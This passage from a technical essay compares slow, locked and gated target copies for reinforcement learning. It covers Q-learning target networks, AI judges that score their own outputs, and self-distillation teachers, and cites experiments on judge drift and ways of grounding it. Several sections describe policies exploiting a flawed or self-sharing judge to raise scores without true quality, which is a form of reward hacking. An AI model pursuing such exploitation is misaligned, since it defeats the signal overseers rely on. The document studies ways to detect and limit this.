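A slow target can also make learning fail. If c = −2, raising the prediction by 1 lowers its target by 2. With h = 0.1 and a copy at every step, the target adjusts after each small move, and the error shrinks by 30% per step. With a copy every 10 steps, the error barely shrinks. With a copy every 11 steps, it grows, because the prediction moves so far towards each outdated target that it overshoots the correct value by more than its error at the last copy.

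Lee proves the equivalent results for any number of weights. For the learner to settle when the target is fixed, the learning rate must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H, the matrix that records how large the features are and how often they occur together in the data. The stability condition then uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run rate at which errors could grow if the agent's preferred actions changed in the worst possible order. If this radius is below 1 when the learner fits each target completely, the learner converges to the exact solution with any sufficiently long interval between target updates, or with any sufficiently slow EMA whose update rate is above zero.

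The guarantee covers only linear predictions and leaves out sampling noise. Intermediate intervals may fail even when both extremes are stable, or work when both are unstable. If complete fitting has a radius above 1, all sufficiently long intervals fail the stability test, but a run may still converge because the worst order of actions may never occur.

A second paper, *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026), replaces the single interval with a weighted average of the results of all possible intervals. One setting varies the mean interval continuously from 1 step to infinity. The guarantees again cover only values near the two extremes. The method keeps the original Bellman equation, so if it converges, it converges to a solution of that equation. A penalty on the weights changes the equation and usually shifts the solution, but a strong enough penalty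 guarantees that exactly one solution exists. Slow updates and fixed anchors differed in the same way in the one-number judge loop.

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives the closest result for neural networks. It proves that learning can converge with off-policy data and nonlinear predictions, under mild regularity conditions and with a well-tuned update frequency. Developers still have to find the right frequency by experiment.

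None of this guarantees accurate values. A limited network's solution to the Bellman equation is only the most self-consistent one that network can represent. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two states and features that can represent the true values almost exactly. As the share of data from one state approaches about 71%, the solution's error grows without limit. A moderate penalty on the weights keeps the error bounded. Without such a penalty, a learner using a target network could move steadily toward a very inaccurate solution.

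### The cost in speed

The delay is easiest to calculate when a table stores every value separately. Ordinary Q-learning is already stable there, so in the absence of noise a target network only slows it down. Lee shows that the worst-case error shrinks over each copying interval by the factor

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᴹ

where α is the learning rate. However long the interval, this factor can't fall below γ. With γ = 0.99, each copy removes at most 1% of the worst-case error, because 99% of any error in the next state's value passes into the target. The table below uses α = 0.1.

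| Copying interval | Steps needed to halve the worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 690 |
| 10 | 1,060 |
| 100 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 69,000 |

A short interval slows learning only a little, since the learner needs several steps to approach each target anyway. With longer intervals, most of the extra waiting is wasted. Neural networks share information between states and may learn much faster than the worst case, so the table shows how the delay grows with the interval but doesn't predict training times. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that their target networks might slow learning, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this.

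Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tried to recover some of the lost speed while keeping the target network. Their method concentrates training on experiences for which the online and target networks give similar estimates, because the delay should do less damage there. On Atari-10, a small set of Atari games, the median gain in peak score was 38%, and training took less than 4% longer.

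### Doing without a target network

Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Target Networks*, computed Bellman targets from the newest weights and added a penalty for moving the network's outputs away from those of an earlier copy. This separates the choice of how recent the targets are from the choice of how strongly to resist change, which a target network ties together. They reported faster and more stable learning than with target networks, including on Atari games. The penalty has the same form as an anchor penalty on a judge's scores.

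*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) kept the target network but trained it continuously to follow the online network, so there was no copying interval to choose. One version also penalised differences between the two networks' outputs. Without much tuning, the method performed about as well as DQN.

A method called PQN drops the target network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses mathematically how PQN stays stable. The analysis relies on a penalty on large weights and on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. On Atari games, PQN ran 50 times as fast as a traditional DQN set-up and saved 26 gigabytes of memory. Most of these gains probably have little to do with the target network. PQN ran many games in parallel on a graphics processor, whereas the traditional set-up ran one at a time on an ordinary processor, and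 the memory saving came from removing the large store of past experience.

PQN also uses more of the environment's rewards in each target. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes PQN as replacing the one-step target with a blend of longer ones. A target that includes ten actual rewards before the network's prediction multiplies that prediction by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. After 100 rewards, the multiplier is 0.37. The network's errors then have less influence on the target, however quickly its weights change.

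So target networks are one effective way to stabilise Q-learning, and their long use doesn't show that every moving learner needs a slow copy.

### How far the comparison with judges goes

The resemblance is closest when a judge labels its own training data, as in the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues. A mistake in the judge then affects its next set of labels, just as a mistake in a value network affects the next Bellman target. When people supply the labels, changing the judge can't change what they think of a given output. The judge still influences, through the policy, which outputs they see, but this feedback is less direct than in Q-learning.

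The slow copy is also used differently, since a target network supplies labels for the value network, whereas a slow judge supplies rewards for the policy. In DDPG, the critic scores the actor's choices much as a judge scores a policy's outputs, but the actor learns from the online critic, and the slow copies only help to compute the critic's training targets. The large difference between 0.72 and 0.22 is therefore evidence that stable labels help, but it does not show whether a policy benefits from slower scores. For a self-labelling judge, the counterpart of a target network would be a lagging judge that labels the online judge's data, and the policy could still learn from the newest scores.

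The most important difference between Q-learning and a judge that trains only on its own scores is the reward r, which enters every Bellman target from outside the network. A value network that gives every action the same value, k, satisfies the Bellman equation only if every reward equals (1 − γ)k, so varied rewards soon produce prediction errors. If the judge gives every output the same score, its labels match its predictions perfectly, and it can stay that way forever.

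In Q-learning, the discount factor γ is the share of an error in the estimates that returns in the next training target. In the one-number judge loop, that share was 1 minus the share of grounding. By this measure, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a judge loop with 1% grounding, and a loop with no grounding corresponds to γ = 1, which the convergence theorems exclude. The theorems also assume that the rewards are correct. If a flawed judge supplied the reward r, Q-learning could converge to accurate estimates of how much that judge would reward each action.

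Developers of Q-learning can also check their value estimates by letting the agent act and adding up the rewards. Lillicrap and colleagues did this for DDPG and found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones. The same check with a policy and a judge would only add up the judge's own scores, so it couldn't replace grounding. Agreement between the slow and online judges couldn't replace it either, because both may have inherited the same mistake.

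The algebra of overshooting does carry over, and it suggests a risk that the one-number judge loop couldn't show. In that loop, a judge that favoured longer summaries always pushed the next judge in the same direction. A real judge might instead overcorrect: if the policy starts padding its answers, the next judge might punish length so severely that the policy becomes too brief, and the judge after that might overcorrect the other way. A long copying interval would give the policy time to adapt fully to each extreme, as in the example with c = −2, whereas frequent updates would let it respond to each correction while the correction was still small.

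Before choosing a long interval between updates to the slow judge, developers could test whether its successive versions converge. They would freeze the slow judge, train the policy and the online judge until both had nearly settled, copy the online judge into the slow one, and repeat. If the differences between successive versions' scores on a fixed set of outputs grew, lengthening the interval would not help. If the differences shrank, a slow judge could make the loop stable, though not necessarily accurate.

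## Experiments that change only how fast the judge moves

According to the algebra, slowing a judge that has no grounding delays its drift but doesn't prevent it. That may be enough if the delay outlasts the training run. Experiments are needed to measure how much the delay helps, preferably ones that change only the judge's speed.

### A world with 4,096 possible outputs

In an earlier essay, *The Path Forward*, Sarr listed several untested ideas for steadying a judge: slower updates, fixed anchors, groups of judges, periodic resets and outside checks. The toy experiment tests all but an anchor penalty.

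Each output is a string of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are small recurrent networks. Sarr first trains the judge until its scores partly agree with true quality, then trains the two networks together. Because there are so few outputs, Sarr can compute exactly the policy's average true quality and the judge's alignment, which is the rank correlation between its scores and true quality.

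In the baseline, the judge updates after every policy update. Across five runs with different random seeds, true quality typically rose sharply in the first iteration and then hardly moved, while the judge's scores kept rising to the end. By the third iteration the policy was producing almost the same output every time, so the judge was training on a very narrow range of outputs. One run settled on much worse outputs than the others.

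| Condition | Final true quality | Final judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updates after every policy update (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| One judge update per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus correction from labelled samples | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average score of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodic reset towards the pretrained judge | 1.770 | 0.718 |
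| Oracle: constant correction towards true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The slower judge raised final quality by 20% over the baseline and stayed much more accurate. Assuming every judge started at the frozen judge's accuracy of 0.718, the baseline judge's accuracy fell by 0.269 and the slower judge's fell by 0.044, about a sixth as much.

The slower judge also received only a tenth as many updates, so it may have drifted less simply because it trained less. Sarr didn't test an EMA or any other lagging copy, so the result supports training a judge less often, and only indirectly supports using a lagging copy.

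The frozen judge's result is harder to explain. Its alignment was the highest of any judge without access to true quality, yet its policy ended barely above the baseline. So slower isn't always better, even in this small setting. Sarr suggests that a frozen judge stops adapting in ways that the policy may need, but the slower judge's updates added no information about true quality either. Perhaps an occasional change in the reward moves the policy off a mediocre output while the policy is still exploring. The periodic resets are consistent with this, since some runs explored usefully after a reset, though others became unstable.

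Alignment across all 4,096 outputs also predicts only roughly what a policy will learn. The frozen judge and the judge with labelled corrections ended with almost equal alignment, 0.718 and 0.715, but their policies reached 1.610 and 1.977. A rank correlation counts mistakes among bad outputs as heavily as mistakes among good ones, but a policy that is already fairly good is affected mostly by mistakes among good outputs.

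Chance may account for some of the differences. Averaging the scores of several judges raised mean quality from 1.594 to 1.747, and Sarr attributes this to avoiding the one bad run, since the best runs got no better. About half of the slower judge's gain could also have come from avoiding a bad run. Sarr also tried several settings of each method and reported the best. Slower updates were tested at three intervals (2, 5 and 10 policy updates), and the labelled correction was tested with three intervals and two sample sizes. The corrected judge's small advantage over the merely slower one, 1.977 against 1.912, could reflect the larger number of settings tried.

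The oracle's 2.214 shows that much better outputs were possible. It isn't a practical method, because its judge had direct access to true quality, but it shows how much grounding the judge could add beyond the best change of speed. The labelled correction is a weaker form of grounding that uses true labels for a held-out 5% sample. Sarr concludes that the correction helps mainly when the judge is already slow, because otherwise the policy stops exploring before the correction can affect it.

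### An image generator that scores its own pictures

An experiment on image generators does include an EMA, and it avoids the problem of unequal training. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) worked with models that can both make and interpret pictures. For each prompt, the model makes 12 pictures in an internal code. The same model then judges whether each picture matches the prompt, before the code is converted into pixels, and the strength of its "Yes" is the reward. This saves computation because training needs neither finished pictures nor a second model to look at them.

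In both conditions, training updates a small set of weights added to a fixed base. In the shared condition, the policy and the judge both use the added weights, so every policy update also changes the judge, although the training objective doesn't reward the judge for giving higher scores. In the frozen condition, the judge uses only the base weights. The conditions differ only in which weights compute the reward.

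Chen and Pan compared the judge with three outside scorers, networks trained to predict which finished pictures people prefer, and averaged the three scorers' results on a common scale. They defined a run's divergence as the change in the judge's average score minus the change in the outside score, each measured in standard deviations of the original model's scores. In their first set of runs, on a model called Scale-RAE with five seeds per condition, divergence ended between 1.93 and 2.99 with a frozen judge and between 4.85 and 6.51 with a shared one.

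High divergence could mean that the judge got worse or only that the policy got better at exploiting it, so Chen and Pan tested the judge directly. Before training, they built a fixed set of 300 prompts, each with one picture that satisfied the prompt and one that didn't, and they never used these pictures as training rewards. The frozen judge scored the better picture higher 81.2% of the time throughout training. For the shared judge, the figure fell to 63.0% in the median run, where guessing would give 50%. Because the test pictures stayed the same, this drop is drift in the strict sense. The figure fell furthest, to 58.5%, when the bad picture was a near miss.

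Sharing weights doesn't always corrupt a judge. Chen and Pan repeated the comparison with a reward based on how well the model could remove noise added to its own pictures. The median divergence was about the same for shared and frozen judges. The pictures became less varied, but their scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed.

### An EMA, a lock and a permanent freeze

A separate set of runs compared four ways to supply the reward, again with five seeds and 2,000 training steps. One used an EMA of the shared judge's weights with β = 0.99. Another let the judge follow the policy for 250 steps, then locked it for the rest of the run. The table reports medians, and the divergence gap is the divergence minus that of a frozen judge.

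| Weights that supply the reward | Divergence gap | Loss of accuracy on the fixed set | Change in outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, updated every step | 3.42 | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| EMA, β = 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Locked after 250 steps | 0.37 | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | −0.01 | 0 | −0.58 |

The EMA removed about 43% of the divergence gap and a third of the accuracy loss. Locking the judge removed 89% of the gap and 69% of the accuracy loss. Across seeds, the gap ranged from 2.84 to 4.18 for the shared judge, from 1.61 to 2.03 for the EMA and from 0.32 to 0.47 for the locked judge, so the ranges did not overlap.

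This EMA helped surprisingly much. With β = 0.99, its steady lag is 99 steps, only 5% of the run. The locked judge, which is the shared judge as it stood at step 250, allows a rough estimate of how much such a short delay should help. By that step the shared judge had lost 0.056, almost a third of its final loss in an eighth of the run. It lost the other 0.124 over the remaining 1,750 steps, or about 0.007 per 99 steps. If the EMA had only supplied the judge from 99 steps earlier, its loss would have been about 0.17, but it was 0.12.

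Averaging may have cancelled some of the random movement in the weights, or the steadier reward may have led the policy along a different path. In the second case, the online judge would also have drifted less, because it shares weights with the policy. Testing the online judge from the EMA run on the fixed set would help distinguish these explanations.

Chen and Pan tried only one decay in this comparison, so the table doesn't show that an EMA is inherently worse than a lock. With β = 0.999 the steady lag would be 999 steps, half the length of the run, and the result might be much closer to the lock's. The difference should return in longer runs, because an EMA, unlike a locked copy, eventually follows a drifting judge.

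Updating the judge for 250 steps before locking it seems to have helped little. These updates were meant to let the judge follow the policy's early changes, so that it would be less out of date once locked. But the outside score fell by 0.54 with the lock and by 0.58 with the permanent freeze, and the ranges across seeds were almost the same. The locked judge also lost some accuracy on the fixed set.

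### Why a judge that never moved still failed

With the judge frozen, the outside score still fell by 0.58, about half of the 1.19 it fell when the judge drifted. Chen and Pan estimate that chance could explain a fall of up to 0.17. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures match their prompts, a larger proportion of the fall remained. In the first set of runs, the model lost 9.4 points with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one.

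The frozen judge was weak on ordinary-looking pictures. The policy's pictures remained varied and, by a likelihood measure, stayed within the original model's typical range. They were coherent but didn't match their prompts. A cat that should have been at the window turned to face the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Three human raters, who didn't know which model had made which picture, compared outputs for 100 prompts. Leaving out ties, they judged the original model more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the model trained on the frozen judge, and in 74% of comparisons with the model trained on the shared one. They had no clear preference for either model's visual quality. The most common faults were in actions, poses and the relative positions of objects.

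The frozen judge also became stale. Its accuracy on the fixed set held steady, but on the policy's current pictures, the rank correlation between its scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run. Some of this fall may come from exploitation, since a policy that learns to produce pictures the judge overrates will make the two sets of scores disagree.

Refreshing the judge on its own labels didn't solve the problem. Chen and Pan trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds they updated the judge on the policy's latest pictures, labeled by the judge itself, and froze it again. This schedule resembles a periodic copy with no grounding. Median agreement with the outside scorers across three seeds recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first refresh but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round.

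Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model was no substitute either. Chen and Pan tried seven strengths of this penalty, which is like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, with five seeds each. None of the 35 runs met both of their criteria: a rise of at least 1.9 in the judge's score, the level their successful method reached, and a fall of no more than 0.17 in the outside score.

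| Strength of the charge | Rise in the judge's score | Change in outside score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | −1.19 |
| 0.1 | 3.41 | −0.90 |
| 0.3 | 2.39 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | −0.48 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.07 |

At every penalty strength up to 0.7, each point gained on the judge's score came with a loss of 0.26 to 0.31 on the outside score. Strengthening the penalty mostly shrank the gain and the loss together. This would make sense if the exploitable pictures are ones the original model might have made anyway, because a penalty for unusual behaviour can't single them out. The ratio improved at the two highest strengths, but there the policy was learning little.

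The test measured learning by the rise in the judge's own score, which is a doubtful measure when the judge is going wrong. All 35 runs also used the shared judge, so they don't show whether a moderate penalty would work better with a locked one.

### Outside scores for one picture in sixteen

The successful method added grounding, in which Chen and Pan converted some of the pictures into pixels and replaced the judge's scores for them with the outside scorers'. They did this with both the locked judge and the shared one.

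| Share of pictures scored from outside | Change in outside score, locked judge | Change in outside score, shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

With the locked judge, outside scoring of one picture in sixteen almost eliminated the fall. With the shared judge, the same amount of outside scoring gave about the same result as the locked judge with none. Even with one picture in four scored, the shared judge did worse than the locked judge at one in sixteen. Slowing the judge therefore made a small amount of outside scoring much more effective, but did not replace it.

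This result is compatible with the one-number loop, where the judge's speed had no effect on where it settled. Grounding trained the judge in that loop, whereas here the outside scores go straight to the policy and the locked judge's mistakes remain.

The outside score is a poor final test because the same scorers now supply part of the reward. On GenEval, which played no part in training, the original model scored 0.495, and training with the locked judge alone lowered this to 0.449. Adding outside scores for one picture in sixteen raised it to 0.544. With more outside scoring, it fell to 0.531 at one picture in four and to 0.515 when the outside scorers rated every picture and the judge rated none. The outside score itself was highest in this last setup, so the policy had probably begun to exploit the outside scorers as well.

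Chen and Pan made more progress by changing how they used the judge. They had the locked judge score each picture and several noisy versions of it. They also kept running the online judge, which no longer supplied any reward, and compared its scores with the locked judge's. When the scores moved unusually far apart, they sent the three pictures that the online judge had raised most to the outside scorers, and used the results to adjust the rewards of the other pictures in the group as well.

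This version reached 0.602 on GenEval with one picture in sixteen scored externally. Training with an independent vision-language model that scored every picture reached 0.560 and took 10.4 seconds per step, compared with 2.9 for this version. On Show-o2, a generator with a different design, this version raised the score from 0.730 to 0.792, while training with the independent model raised it to 0.768.

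Much of that gain came from scoring the noisy versions. Timing the outside checks by the gap between the judges, instead of on a fixed schedule, added 0.9 GenEval points. Still, this is another good use for an old copy of a judge, because growing disagreement between the two copies is an easily measured sign that something has changed and outside evidence is worth collecting.

### A changing reward without a feedback loop

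In both of these experiments the policy influences the judge, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the changing reward itself. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a case without this influence. Three simulated agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. A frozen language model reads an instruction, such as to avoid collisions, and writes weights for five hand-made features of the agents' behaviour. The weighted features supply a bonus about 5% as large as the main reward. Nothing the agents do affects the weights.

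Without the bonus, the agents succeeded 74.4% of the time. When the language model rewrote the weights before every episode, success fell to 15.2%. It rose to 84.1% when Keddouri and colleagues held the weights fixed within each phase of training, and to 86.7% when they used an EMA. Each figure is the mean of five seeds, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

The EMA had a decay of 0.8, so it lagged by four episodes and passed on almost all of a new instruction within 20 episodes. It therefore can't have slowed lasting changes much. But it could smooth out differences between the language model's successive answers to the same instruction, reducing their variance to about 11% of its original value if the answers were independent. This suggests that rapid jitter can ruin training even when the reward isn't drifting, and that a very short average may be enough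 to fix it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the learner and the task. The agents used QMIX, a form of Q-learning for teams that trains on stored experience, so the stored rewards still reflect old weights. This problem doesn't arise when a policy trains only on fresh outputs. With a simpler method that also used stored experience, rewriting the weights every episode gave 75.2% success, against 81.6% with the EMA and 80.0% with no bonus. On a foraging task that the QMIX agents almost never solved without help, rewriting the weights every episode worked about as well as the EMA, with 95.0% success against 95.9%.

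The experiment does not show how to choose the decay β. In a preliminary test with one run per setting, final success was 85% with β = 0.5, 57.5% with 0.7, 86% with 0.8, 42% with 0.9 and about 75% with both 0.95 and 0.99. The pattern is erratic, so it probably reflects differences between runs more than the effect of the decay.

A sudden change in the reward can also do harm, even if the reward then stays fixed. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team that succeeded 80% of the time, changed the weights once to suit a new instruction, and held them fixed for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less with each of the three instructions they tried. Periodic copies of a judge also change the reward all at once, so they may carry a similar risk. However, the phased schedule also made abrupt changes, and it still beat the version without a bonus.

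## Experiments on slowly updated teachers in language-model training

Few experiments update a judge slowly, but many do this with a self-teacher, which is an earlier or averaged copy of the model being trained. The current model, called the student, answers a question without extra information. The self-teacher is then given that answer along with extra information, such as a correct solution, and computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

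### How a self-teacher resembles a judge

Let p be the student's probability for a token it wrote and q the teacher's probability for the same token. One common loss is the average of log(p/q) over the student's tokens. Reducing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of log(q/p) for each token, if each token gets credit only for its own reward. For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is log 0.2, or about −1.61. The judge in Ma and colleagues' example used the same formula for whole responses, so a self-teacher is close to a judge that scores every token.

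A student that matches the teacher's probabilities also can't improve any further on its training objective, whereas a policy can often keep raising a judge's score. This difference should limit exploitation. However, drift may be worse because the teacher is a copy of the student. Any flaw the student develops can pass directly into the teacher, as happened with the image generator that judged its own pictures.

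Slow teachers were common in image recognition before they reached language models. Mean Teacher (2017) trains a classifier to agree with an EMA copy of itself on unlabelled images. Momentum Contrast, or MoCo (2020), trains a network to match two versions of a picture against stored encodings of other pictures. It uses an EMA copy of the network to keep old and new encodings comparable. Bootstrap Your Own Latent, or BYOL (2020), drops the other pictures and trains a network to predict its EMA copy's encoding of a second version of the same picture. The network and its copy could satisfy this objective by encoding every picture identically, but in practice they usually don't.

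### Twelve schedules over 100 steps

The most detailed comparison of schedules is in *When Should the Teacher Move?* by Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. The student writes four responses to each question. When the teacher scores a response, the teacher's prompt includes one of the other three that reached the correct answer, if any did.

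They describe their two EMAs by the share of new weights mixed in at each step, 0.1 and 0.04, which correspond to β values of 0.9 and 0.96 respectively. Entropy in the table measures how spread out the student's next-token predictions are, averaged over the run.

| Teacher | Mean age, in steps | Entropy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every step | 0 | about 1.05 | none (stopped at step 16) |
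| Copy every 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Copy every 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 steps | 1 to 4.5 | 0.55 to 2.00 | 0.596 to 0.673 |
| Copy every 20 steps | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.629 |
| EMA, β = 0.9 | 9 | 1.42 | 0.645 |
| Copy every 50 steps | 24.5 | 0.50 | 0.755 |
| EMA, β = 0.96 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.713 |
| Frozen from the start | not applicable | 0.44 | 0.697 |

The fastest schedules failed because responses grew uncontrollably long. With a copy at every step, responses passed 8,000 tokens by step 10. With a copy every two steps, the average length jumped from about 2,600 to 6,700 tokens between steps 87 and 88.

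Guo and colleagues conclude that stability comes from freezing the teacher completely between copies, not from the teacher's age, because copying every 50 steps beat an EMA with the same mean age. But at a mean age of about 9 steps, the EMA scored slightly higher than the periodic copy, although its entropy was much higher. Copying every 20 steps also did worse than never copying. And in a 100-step run, only the first of the copies made every 50 steps can affect training, since the second comes too late. The sweep therefore supports making one copy halfway through more strongly than it supports periodic copying in general.

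### Collapse in longer runs

The ranking changed over 300 steps. The student whose teacher was copied every 50 steps reached an accuracy of 0.744 at step 187, but its responses became repetitive and its accuracy fell to 0 at step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues blame the copy at step 150, when the student's entropy was about 0.98, roughly twice its usual level. That copy transferred the student's unstable state to the teacher all at once, and the teacher then trained the student to remain unstable.

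An experiment that froze the 50-step schedule's teacher at step 100 and kept it frozen until step 300 supports this explanation. Training did not collapse, and accuracy ended at 0.765. If the two runs were otherwise alike, the copy at step 150 was the only difference before the collapse. Training with a teacher frozen from the start also avoided collapse, and accuracy ended at 0.725.

The EMA with β = 0.96 failed more gradually. Accuracy peaked at 0.798 and ended at 0.713, while entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. Lasting changes in the student still reached the teacher, but more slowly.

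### Copying only after the student improves

Guo and colleagues then replaced the fixed interval with three conditions, or gates. Every five steps, they copy the student into the teacher if all three hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
2. The average training reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy.
3. The longest response in the last five steps is at most 3.2 times the average length.

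This schedule ended with a test accuracy of 0.806, the best result of the long runs. It made copies at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward never rose enough to allow a fourth, so the teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, during which test accuracy rose from 0.752. The second gate guarantees an eventual freeze because the reward can't exceed 1 and each copy requires a gain of more than 0.05, so there will always be fewer than 20 copies, however long the run. The result resembles Chen and Pan's locked judge, except that the student's performance determines when the lock begins.

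| Gate removed | Copies | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| 30-step wait | 12 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| Reward improvement | 6 | 0.781 | 0 (collapse at step 218) |
| Response length | 4 | 0.792 | 0.771 |

The student's state at each copy seems to matter more than the number of copies, which doesn't explain why the run with six copies collapsed and the run with 12 did not. The length gate had a smaller effect. Without it, the student was copied into the teacher at step 127, when the longest response was 3.41 times the average, and the final score was 0.035 lower. Each row is a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

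The reward gate is a form of grounding because it relies on an answer key. The reward is 1 if the student's chosen option matches the key and 0 otherwise, and each decision to copy is based on 320 responses scored this way. Every schedule used the key to choose the successful response shown to the teacher, but only the gated schedule also used it to decide when to copy. The 50-step schedule collapsed even though its teacher was given successful responses chosen with the key.

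Developers who train a judge because they have no answer key can't use the same gate. A gate based on the judge's own average score would probably have approved copies of Chen and Pan's shared judge while it was deteriorating. A gate based on a small set of trusted labels would be safer.

Guo and colleagues also tested three other tasks, using the gate settings they had chosen from the 100-step chemistry runs. The table gives final accuracy after 300 steps, with the peak in brackets.

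| Task | Test questions | Copy every 50 steps | EMA, β = 0.96 | Gated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 210 | 0 (0.744) | 0.713 (0.798) | 0.806 (0.809) |
| Biology | 50 | 0 (0.560) | 0.471 (0.569) | 0.485 (0.573) |
| Physics | 80 | 0.670 (0.702) | 0.660 (0.728) | 0.703 (0.735) |
| Tool use | 394 | 0.467 (0.612) | 0.481 (0.641) | 0.536 (0.643) |

The gated copy ended with the highest accuracy on every task, but its lead over the EMA in biology was less than one question. It also lost a good deal of accuracy after its peak in biology and tool use, so the gates did not make training fully stable. The peak accuracies of the gated copy and the EMA differed by at most 0.011. A developer who saved the best version of the student would therefore gain little from the gates, although finding that version also requires trusted answers.

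With three random seeds each for chemistry and biology, training with the 50-step schedule collapsed in all six runs, between steps 120 and 230. None of the corresponding runs with the EMA or the gated copy collapsed.

### A study in which the fastest teacher did best

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, found almost the opposite. They also used Qwen3-8B, but trained it on 14,717 mathematics problems. The student receives only the problem, while the teacher also receives the beginning of a verified solution. In the runs below, the student also trains on shorter versions of its own answers that a checker has confirmed as correct.

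Their decay is the share of the *old* teacher kept at each step, so it equals β and reverses Guo and colleagues' convention. They tested decays of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which weight the teacher heavily toward very recent versions of the student. Accuracy is measured on 120 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each, using the best saved version of each student.

| Teacher | Mean age, in steps | Best accuracy | Step of best accuracy |
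|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every step | 0 | 65.97% | 100 |
| EMA, β = 0.3 | 0.4 | 65.35% | 150 |
| EMA, β = 0.5 | 1 | 64.51% | 100 |
| EMA, β = 0.7 | 2.3 | 65.00% | 100 |
| Copy every 10 steps | 4.5 | 63.47% | 100 |
| Copy every 20 steps | 9.5 | 63.26% | 200 |
| Copy every 30 steps | 14.5 | 60.00% | 200 |
| Frozen from the start | not applicable | 41.04% | 50 |

Every EMA beat every periodic copy but was also younger than all of them. Accuracy falls almost steadily with age regardless of the update rule, so the table is better evidence for recent teachers than for EMAs. The differences among the most accurate schedules are also small, and Yin and colleagues ran each schedule only once. In the run with β = 0.5, accuracy went from 64.5% to 62.3% and back to 64.2% between saved versions. The gap of at least 19 points between moving and frozen teachers is much harder to attribute to chance.

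### What might explain the disagreement

The two studies conflict less when scored the same way. Yin and colleagues report the score of each student's best version, and by that measure Guo and colleagues also found that the EMA beat the 50-step copy on all four tasks. In chemistry, the EMA's peak score averaged 0.795 over three seeds, compared with 0.752 for the copy.

Scoring each student by its best version also hides later instability, which occurred in the mathematics study too. The score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose teacher was copied at every step fell from 26.88% at step 50 to 1.53% at step 200, when its responses were reaching the 32,000-token limit. A 4-billion-parameter student trained without the shorter answers fell from 60.00% to 49.58% over the same steps. The 8-billion-parameter student was stable until training ended at step 200, but some of the chemistry collapses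 came later.

The tasks may explain more. Qwen3-8B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Before training, it solved 19.51% of the competition problems with this mode off and 62.08% with it on. Yin and colleagues trained it with the mode off and reached 65.97%, while the average response grew from 3,922 tokens to 17,561. Much of the training probably restored long, self-correcting reasoning that the model could already do.

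A teacher copied from the student at every step would reinforce this habit because, unlike a frozen teacher, it learns to check its work as the student does. Yin and colleagues measured the change on a fixed set of wrong answers. Over training, the teacher's probability of stopping at the end of a wrong answer fell from 90.4% to 41.3%. Its probability of producing a word such as "Wait", at points where the original response had started to reconsider, rose from 32.8% to 77.4%.

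Longer responses were a problem in chemistry because Guo and colleagues limited them to 8,192 tokens, and a response that hit the limit before giving its answer scored 0. The same feedback between student and teacher could therefore help in one study and ruin training in the other.

The feedback can also make responses shorter. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs? (2026)* compared a fixed teacher with an EMA teacher at β = 0.95 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The EMA teacher led to shorter responses and a larger loss of accuracy. The paper's proposed explanation is that the student learns to sound more confident, which makes the teacher updated from it more confident too.

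Other differences are harder to assess. The chemistry runs used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. When Yin and colleagues tried that loss, their student scored 17.99%, lower than before training. Yin and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights. Nobody has run both sets of schedules with the same loss and task.

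### Other comparisons of teacher speed

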